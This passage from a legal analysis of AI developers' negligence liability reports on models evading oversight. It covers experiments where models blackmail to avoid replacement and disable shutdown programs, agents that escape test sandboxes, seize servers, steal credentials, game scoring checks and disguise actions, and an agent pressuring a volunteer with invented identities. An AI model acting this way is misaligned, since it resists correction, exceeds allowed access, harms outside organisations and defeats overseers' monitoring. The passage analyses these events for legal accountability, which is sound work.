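Most of these rules come from product cases, and it is unsettled whether AI is a product. In *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a Consumer Finance Monitor podcast interview, Mark Geistfeld, the New York University professor who leads the American Law Institute's AI project, suggests a way to decide. He reasons that physical goods count as products because the manufacturer's safety decisions are built into them, so a court can judge the goods separately from the company's conduct. Negligence and most failure-to-warn claims both depend on what the company should have known, so on that question the classification mainly affects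 the burden of proof. The test-escape families have only a negligence claim, so they would carry that burden, with the help of the developer's test records.

Developers also have to respond to what they learn after release. Under *Feldman*, a manufacturer that discovers a danger later may have to take reasonable steps to tell customers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also restrict or withdraw it. A developer that has published the weights is closer to the tannery in *Cambridge Water*, whose solvent was already beyond its control when the danger became clear. Lord Goff did not hold the tannery liable for the pollution that continued afterwards.

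### The European development-risk defence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs older products. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Judges may presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

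Manufacturers keep a version of the state-of-the-art defence, which European lawyers call the development-risk defence. The manufacturer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The period of control can include time when the company is still supplying software updates.

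The EU's 1985 product liability directive sets a stricter standard than constructive knowledge in an American negligence case. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect could not have been discovered, but the measure is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what a reasonable company would have found at reasonable cost. The EU's Court of Justice read the directive this way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court in the case, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could still use the defence, because the discovery would not really be accessible to it.

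The English judge Mr Justice Burton interpreted the 1985 defence even more narrowly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case about people who caught hepatitis C from transfusions. For some of the period no screening test existed, so the blood service could not have identified the infected bags. Burton held it liable anyway, because it knew that some blood carried the infection. The blood banks' association in *Snyder* lost because it had not recommended an available precaution, but under Burton's reading a producer that knew of the risk could be liable even if no precaution was available.

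On that reading, AI developers could not excuse a harmful act by saying that they had no way to find the particular fault in advance, because they know that models sometimes act against instructions. A developer would answer that the defect was narrower, such as a new method of evading controls. The result would again depend on how the court described the danger, but the developer would have the burden of proof. A claimant would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect or than the law required.

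Governments can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive. The new directive lets countries keep such rules and add exclusions for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

The directive would not help the families in the test-escape case, because the developer had not supplied the model to anyone. They would have to prove fault under the law of whichever country heard the case. Kierans and colleagues note that in early 2025 the EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in such claims.

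## How foreseeable alignment failures are in 2026

Most of the useful evidence about misalignment appeared between late 2024 and the autumn of 2026, so what a competent frontier AI developer should have known about it depends on the date. The evidence ranges from general warnings by company leaders to real break-ins by AI agents. The specific evidence matters most in court, as with the reports on the World Trade Center car park.

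### Warnings and statutes

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A plaintiff could use it against any of the three companies, whose managers could then hardly claim they had never considered that an AI system might be lethal. But the statement described no mechanism and recommended no precaution, so it is much weaker evidence than the security engineer's message in the test-escape case.

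California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is more detailed. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to a loss above the Act's threshold, such as more than 50 deaths. The loss must also involve the model doing one of several listed things. These include an unsupervised cyberattack, an unsupervised act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and evading the control of its developer or user.

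The test-escape case fits this definition, because 61 patients died in a cyberattack that no person directed. The Act also requires the largest developers to publish how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. So from January 2026, these companies had to put in writing how they would deal with roughly the danger the engineer had described.

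The Act is good evidence that the danger was well enough known for legislators to describe it. The developer can correctly respond that the Act applies only to foreseeable risks, so it does not decide whether a particular risk is foreseeable. The Act also gives injured people no right to sue, because the state's attorney general enforces it. In Arizona, a duty to a stranger must be based on a statute or other public policy, so a family suing there would have to find an Arizona or federal law rather than rely on this Act.

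New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also covers models that autonomously do what would be a crime if a person did it. In Congress, a bipartisan bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft is dated July 13, 2026, three days before anyone outside the companies knew about the Hugging Face breach. The bill would also require developers to report loss-of-control events, but only those that happen outside structured testing. Its drafters apparently did not expect a test to cause such an event, which slightly helps a developer argue that its agent's escape from a test was unforeseeable.

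### Experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on sixteen models from several developers. Each model managed a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage reduced one of the 96 percent rates to 37 percent. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs.

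Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown program even when told to leave it alone. Under some conditions the rate reached 97 percent.

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research measured how often models secretly broke rules, for example by withholding information they should have reported. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13 percent of test cases, and special training cut this to 0.4 percent. The researchers warned that part of the improvement might have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

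By the start of 2026, then, a competent developer knew that its models might disobey instructions that got in the way of a task. None of these experiments involved an attack on a real company, so they are evidence of a general tendency but little evidence of where an escaped agent would go.

### System cards and risk reports

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it and what they found. A company cannot easily disown these documents, and some of them describe behaviour very close to an escape.

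OpenAI's September 2024 system card for o1 describes a hacking exercise in which the target machine had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test infrastructure's set-up and used it to get the answer directly. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but pointed out that when the goal proved impossible, the model gained more access and used it to meet the goal in an unexpected way. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a sandbox and contact a researcher. The model escaped and sent the message, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

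In February and March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of several companies. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the results, states that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", copies that run without permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments withstand active efforts to shut them down.

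Ordinary businesses had noticed problems too. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a survey by the security company SailPoint in which 39 percent of respondents said that AI agents had accessed systems without authorisation. The figure is weak evidence of misalignment because many of these cases may have been ordinary errors, and SailPoint sells products that control such access.

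### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI never meant to release. As in the test-escape case, the agents ran in a sandbox with reduced safeguards. There were 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have had no solution.

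The following sequence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report. The server in the table is internal and was meant only to supply the agents with software.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Tried to reach the internet through the server, and began leaving one another notes on it | No response on record |
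| May 26 | Reached the internet | At about this time, an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, cut off the agents' access, made repairs and resumed testing |
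| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert led staff to stop the tests and then to connect the agents with Hugging Face |
| July 23–29 | | Shut down the research model and its relatives, finding one last copy on July 29 |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, and copied a small amount of private test data to a public page. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used people's accounts on four other services. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face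 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were the attackers until July 20, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers.

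OpenAI already had a precaution much like the monitor in the test-escape case, a program that reads models' written reasoning. It used the program on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's internal use of coding agents, but not on the July tests. The company estimates that the program would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the version in use in August, after OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so a defence lawyer could question whether the earlier version would have done as well.

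METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve properly and were looking for a way to trick the scoring program. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI also quotes agents that refused to take part because they considered it unethical. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because the scoring program did not run the check they were trying to get around.

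METR's inquiry focused on the week of the attack and did not examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published version, but METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

The June 27 and July 7 entries are the most damaging to OpenAI on foreseeability. OpenAI acknowledges that the staff who answered the June alert had linked it to agents using the server as a message board and as a route into the network, but says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. The leaders' lack of understanding would probably not help the company much in court, because American law ordinarily treats what employees learn in their work as known to their employer. OpenAI has a better argument about the repairs, because its staff had fixed a serious fault before restarting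 the tests, and the agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about. But the staff fixed one flaw at a time, and by then the company had seen the agents look for others.

OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face wrote that it matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). Both descriptions can be true, since a harm can be foreseeable before it has happened.

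### The disclosures that followed

The breach prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs, starting on July 23. By the next day, its staff had found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents. In the most serious one, a model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's database. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

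Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had mistakenly run the exercises with an open internet connection, while the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. The models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. But Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. For a negligence claim, the speed of the review may matter more than how Anthropic classifies the incidents. Anthropic could have learned of the April incident within a day or so at any time before July, which is close to the definition of constructive knowledge.

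On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so this was not an escape, and some of the agents had misleading instructions. AISI wrote that it had not anticipated such severe behaviour. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

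The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular because the site had the same name as the exercise's fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar incident within two days. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a flaw in another organisation's service, again after Irregular had left internet access open. Irregular replied that this was the problem Anthropic had already described, and that no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack had taken place.

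Another incident came to light in September. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers, beginning in May. The agents had used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding detection. The researchers linked them to OpenAI through the names the agents used, server logs and later visits by company employees. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without announcing it. OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not been able to review.

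### The lawsuits and investigations

On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court over the breach. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its laws against computer fraud. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident, and it asks for a court order (an injunction) to stop OpenAI from causing further break-ins.

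LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding finding out something one strongly suspects. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the suit as alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. The theory is demanding because laws against hacking usually require knowledge, as security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He also noted that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A negligence plaintiff would need to show only that OpenAI should have recognised the danger, so the June 27 alert could be enough for a negligence claim even if LASST loses.

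Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a broader suit in San Francisco on November 12 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that month that they too rely on California's law against unfair business practices, but want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence that the companies know the danger, they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. These warnings are general and apply to a whole industry, unlike LASST's detailed record of one company's conduct. They show that the companies took the danger seriously, but give a judge little help in deciding which practice to forbid.

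On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. The original complaint, from the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT users. It alleges that the company knew its product was dangerous and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, and attorneys general in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, among others, are also investigating the breach, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) has separately questioned Meta about its containment, its monitoring and who may authorise tests with reduced safeguards. These inquiries could matter for later negligence cases because nearly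 all the public evidence about the breach comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, and subpoenaed documents might settle who knew what and when. Four people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged investigation.

### Objections to the evidence

Developers can fairly say that experimenters contrived the situations in which models behaved worst. The *Agentic Misalignment* experiments left the models few harmless options, and Anthropic wrote that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. But artificial conditions did not always make the models behave worse. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent when it wrote that it was in a test.

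The objection is also much weaker for accidents in a developer's own tests. OpenAI itself had reduced the July agents' safeguards and set their impossible exercises, although it had not intended the exercises to be impossible. A company that runs its models under strange conditions has to consider how they behave under those conditions. The evidence applies less well to products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public version of ChatGPT reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A developer whose ordinary customer service agent caused a disaster could cite that result in its defence.

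Experts disagree about the dangers, but mostly about whether AI systems might one day escape human control altogether. By mid-2026 there was little dispute that agents cheat and exploit weaknesses in tests. Even people who reject talk of "rogue" AI tend to think that the developers should have anticipated the break-ins. Nguyen and her co-authors treat the breach as an ordinary failure of safeguards. They write that the incidents "were not unforeseeable 'escapes'", and point out that OpenAI first saw warning signs 64 days before it shut down the last copy. Their timeline mistakenly attaches METR's figures for July 8 to 13 to the alert of June 27. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that she was surprised the developers had not anticipated such events better. Scientific doubt would not protect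 a developer if the danger was foreseeable, just as it did not protect the blood banks' association in *Snyder*.

A chief executive who warns of extinction may be speculating or arguing for regulation, so jurors should not treat the warning as proof that the company knew of a fault in its systems. These warnings need support from evidence closer to the accident, such as test results, an alert or a message from staff. But a developer has at least a reason to investigate a danger that its leaders and legislators have described and that also appears in its own test reports.

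### An escape that breaches data

In 2023, a developer could have called it far-fetched that an agent would escape a test and take private data from a company nobody had told it to attack. By early 2026, the o1 incident, the shutdown experiments and SB 53 had made this a danger that a competent developer should have considered, at least when testing hacking skills with the safeguards off. The developer could still have argued that no published case had involved an attack on an outsider. A jury would probably have decided the question, and the result would have depended heavily on the developer's own records. OpenAI's position became much worse after May 26, when its staff saw agents on the internet without permission, and very difficult after June 27.

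By August 2026, four organisations had disclosed actual or attempted intrusions, with causes that included unknown flaws, a misconfigured connection and a deliberate decision to allow internet access. After these disclosures, no frontier AI developer could plausibly deny that such intrusions are foreseeable. A developer sued over a new breach would have to defend the quality of its precautions.

### The test-escape case

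Suppose the test-escape developer ran its test in March 2026. The January round and the engineer's message made an escape foreseeable, so the question is whether the deaths were foreseeable too. SB 53, which had been in force for two months, linked unsupervised cyberattacks by AI models to deaths on this scale, and attacks by human criminals had already disrupted hospitals. But no agent was known to have harmed an outsider, and the engineer had not mentioned any danger to life in the message. The families would probably have reached a jury and had a somewhat better than even chance of winning on this issue.

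If the same thing happened in March 2027, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case. The July agents targeted an unrelated organisation as a possible source of help with a test, which is roughly how the hypothetical agent reaches the hospitals' maintenance firm. They also crashed one of OpenAI's own servers by overloading it, much as the hypothetical agent stalls the hospitals' machines. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that hospitals would soon face many more attacks as AI made hacking cheaper, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Although the letter was about attackers who use AI, not escaped agents, a company that signed it could not easily claim that it had never connected AI hacking with hospitals.

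The developer's remaining argument would be that the July breach injured nobody, so it had learned only that escaped agents steal data. A few jurors might accept this, but after the breach and the open letter, most would probably expect a developer to foresee the danger to patients.

### A deliberate seizure of control

In the last harm, AI agents deliberately take control of vital systems away from people and thousands die, although courts and companies survive. Before July 2026, the evidence that this could happen was mainly general warnings, theoretical arguments and contrived experiments. METR's early-2026 finding that agents could not protect a rogue deployment from a determined shutdown would have helped the defence. A judge might reasonably have held that a developer could not have foreseen such an event, or that the deaths were not among the risks that made a particular lapse careless.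 The families' best evidence would have been SB 53, which lists evading a developer's control as a route to mass deaths, and the companies' own plans. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, for example, treated misalignment as a main source of severe harm.

The July breach strengthened the case but did not prove it. Hundreds of agents cooperated without instructions, took over systems, and went on to seek access and credentials for the group. METR found that they disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI itself concluded that current models could cause "loss-of-control incidents". But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published reports suggests that they aimed to gain power over people or hurt anyone. Some refused to join in, and OpenAI was able to shut down all the agents.

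A jury in late 2026 could therefore find that a frontier AI developer should have recognised some risk of this harm, especially if the developer had discussed that risk in its own safety plans. It could also find the opposite, because deliberate mass killing is very different from cheating on a test. The plaintiffs' case would be strongest if the developer had ignored signs that its agents were resisting shutdown or hiding what they did, since the monitoring it should have installed in response would also guard against a takeover. Without such signs, the developer could accept that a takeover was conceivable and still deny that a reasonable company would have done more to prevent it.

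## Small probabilities of enormous losses

A developer is disputing breach if it accepts that an AI takeover was conceivable but denies that a reasonable company would have done more to prevent it. People sensibly ignore many dangers they foresee, because the danger is slight or the precaution would cost too much. Courts have to decide how small a risk must be before a careful person may ignore it, which is especially hard for AI disasters that look improbable but would kill thousands of people.

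### A barge, a cricket ball and an oil spill

The usual American test for negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the tug *Carroll* was moving barges in New York Harbor. Two men from the tug adjusted the ropes holding the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, but the ropes gave way and six barges drifted off. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because the attendant who should have been aboard had gone ashore the evening before. The companies responsible for the tug argued that the barge's owner should share the loss.

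Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He concluded only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have kept somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

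Precautions rarely remove a risk completely, so the formula works better if B is the cost of a particular precaution and P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of the loss. Suppose a $1 million alarm cuts the chance of a $100 million fire from 3 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, falls from $3 million to $1 million. This $2 million reduction exceeds the cost of the alarm, so omitting the alarm is negligent under the formula.

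English judges reached a similar position without a formula. In August 1947 a batsman at a cricket club near Manchester hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone outside her house almost 100 yards away. The top of the fence was 17 feet above the pitch, and balls had reached the road about six times in 38 years. The club could therefore foresee that a ball might hit somebody, but the House of Lords held in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that it was not liable. Lord Porter required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate" an injury. Lord Reid thought a reasonable man would disregard a risk only if it was extremely small, so he considered the case close to the borderline.

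Later judges have not read *Bolton* as permission to ignore every unlikely accident. In the High Court case *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), a cricket ball had injured a woman's eye as she walked through a London park. Mr Justice Stewart ruled for the council because anyone on the path could see the game, so a warning sign would have been pointless. But he took from *Bolton* the rule that a court must consider how likely an accident is, how serious it could be and what measures could prevent it.

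The cost of precautions decided the second lawsuit over oil spilled from the *Wagon Mound*, brought by the owners of two damaged ships. According to H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, the trial judge found that the crew would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and dismissed the negligence claim. The Privy Council held the ship's operator liable in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound) (No 2)* (1966). Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable man would neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The crew had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and stopping it would have saved money.

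Lord Reid set a minimum by requiring the risk to be real and not "far-fetched", but Hand's formula has none. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive is an expected harm of $80 million, so the formula would require any precaution that removed that chance for less than that. A court that excludes far-fetched risks avoids this result, but it must decide whether a warning about AI describes a real risk or a far-fetched one. The evidence from 2026 makes that much easier to decide for an agent that escapes from a test than for one that seizes control of vital systems.

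In the test-escape case, the 61 deaths are a $610 million loss at the same value per life. A $2 million monitor would pass Hand's test if it lowered the chance of the disaster by more than about 0.33 percentage points. The developer would add the cost of the two-week delay, and if that were $50 million, the monitor would have to lower the chance by about 8.5 percentage points. The families have two good answers. Sales that go to a competitor are a loss to the developer but mostly not to the public, and the calculation omits the smaller harms that the monitor would also have prevented, such as stolen data and crashed servers.

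### A $200 billion disaster

Ramakrishnan uses an invented example to argue that negligence gives developers better incentives than strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt them. A developer worth $5 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm if it takes no precautions. It can choose one of three safety regimes, and the table shows what each adds to the one above it.

| Safety regime | Total cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Extra cost | Extra harm avoided |
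|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | | |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step avoids much more harm than it costs, so the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime.

The developer calculates differently because it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Under strict liability, it pays for the safety regime and, if the disaster happens, loses everything. With the basic regime, its expected cost is $10 million plus 1 percent of $5 billion, or $60 million. Under negligence, it loses everything only if the disaster happens and a court finds that it was careless. The next table assumes that the court never makes a mistake and that the developer cares only about money.

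| Safety regime | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if the court requires the comprehensive regime | Under negligence, if the court accepts the advanced regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | **$60 million** | **$60 million** | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $75 million | **$50 million** |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

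Under strict liability the developer would choose the basic regime. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a "significant rational incentive" to adopt the two costlier ones, and that the strength of this incentive depends on how closely the court's view of reasonable care tracks reductions in risk. For the advanced regime, this holds only if the court accepts that regime as reasonable care. A court that applied the Hand formula correctly would demand the comprehensive regime, and the developer would then choose the basic one instead.

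A developer will not adopt the $200 million comprehensive regime under either rule, however the court defines reasonable care. If it takes no precautions, it has a 2 percent chance of losing $5 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million.

Uncertainty about the verdict weakens the incentive further. If a developer with the basic regime would certainly lose in court, the advanced regime is worth buying only if it gives the developer more than a 60 percent chance of winning.

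The result depends on the developer's wealth. Under strict liability, a developer would choose the advanced regime if it were worth more than $8 billion and the comprehensive one if it were worth more than $37.5 billion. Under a negligence rule that required the comprehensive regime, it would choose that regime if it were worth more than $30 billion. In this example, a correctly applied negligence rule does better than strict liability only for companies worth between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. The largest developers are worth more than that, but they face the same problem if the possible harm runs to trillions.

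Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for precautions that make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. In another of his examples, a developer can choose between a release with a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller one. Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion and the safer release would improve its chance of a favourable verdict by ten percentage points. Under negligence, the safer release would be worth $800 million to it.

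He also thinks negligence liability gives cautious people inside a company more influence. A general counsel can tell managers that good testing might save the company in court, but cannot make that argument under strict liability. This seems plausible even where calculations weigh against the costlier regime, since companies do not make every safety decision by calculating expected losses.

### Charging for near misses

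Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that, because a court could not collect full damages from an insolvent defendant after a catastrophe, it should collect them earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The court would add that sum as punitive damages, or $20 million per participant.

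Weil acknowledges that this would require a change in the law. Punitive damages now depend on malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in this example. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil answers that any safety regulator has to make such estimates too, and before the failure has revealed anything about the system.

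The proposal also works only if near misses are fairly common, as Weil accepts. Suppose the $5 billion developer, under strict liability, would also have to pay the expected harm of its chosen regime after a near miss, and that a near miss is equally likely under every regime. It would adopt the comprehensive regime only if the chance of a near miss was above about one in six. If the chance was 1 percent, it would stay with the basic regime.

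Weil also proposes that legislatures require liability insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that an insurer examines the developer's precautions before release. In the example, under strict liability, $10 billion of insurance priced according to the risk would move the developer from the basic to the advanced regime, but would not be enough to move it to the comprehensive one.

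### A hundredfold disagreement

Nobody knows the real probabilities. Suppose one expert gives the figures in Ramakrishnan's example, and another keeps the same costs but thinks every probability is a hundred times lower. On the second expert's figures, the basic regime cuts the risk from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent.

| Step | Extra cost | Harm avoided, original figures | Harm avoided, ten times less likely | Harm avoided, a hundred times less likely |
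|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $80 million | $8 million |
| Regime the formula requires | | Comprehensive | Advanced | Basic |

Both experts agree that the disaster is foreseeable, and even the more optimistic one would require the basic regime. But they disagree about $190 million of spending, so whether a developer that bought only the basic regime was careful or badly negligent depends on which expert the jury believes. On either of the lower sets of figures, the $5 billion developer would save money by taking no precautions, whether the rule was strict liability or an accurate negligence standard.

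A jury that thinks the optimist is probably right should still account for the chance that the pessimist is right, because a careful developer would. A plaintiff must show that each element is more likely than not, but that standard does not justify adopting the optimist's figures and requiring only the basic regime. If there is a one in ten chance that the pessimist is right, the advanced regime still avoids $109 million in expected harm for an extra $40 million, so a careful developer would adopt it. The comprehensive regime would avoid another $87 million for $150 million, so the formula would not require it.

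Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, because judges usually ask them only how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The figures still help show which disagreements matter. When a precaution costs as little as the basic regime, the developer has to adopt it even if experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Judging a small risk after the disaster

Jurors hear about a small risk only after it has caused a disaster, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias).

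Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence, using a case about a city that could have paid for an extra precaution against flooding. Some participants decided before any flood, as if at an administrative hearing, and 24 percent thought the city should take the precaution. Others read the same evidence as jurors in a lawsuit after a flood, and about 57 percent found the city negligent for not taking it. The jurors also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A third group received a warning about hindsight, which made no significant difference.

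Other researchers have also found hindsight bias using different materials, though none of them exactly repeated the flood experiment. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, found it among adults eligible for jury service who considered a railway accident. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich described a case to 167 federal magistrate judges and told them how the appeal had ended. The judges tended to say they would have predicted whichever result they had been told. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original laboratory experiments from the 1970s and found the bias again.

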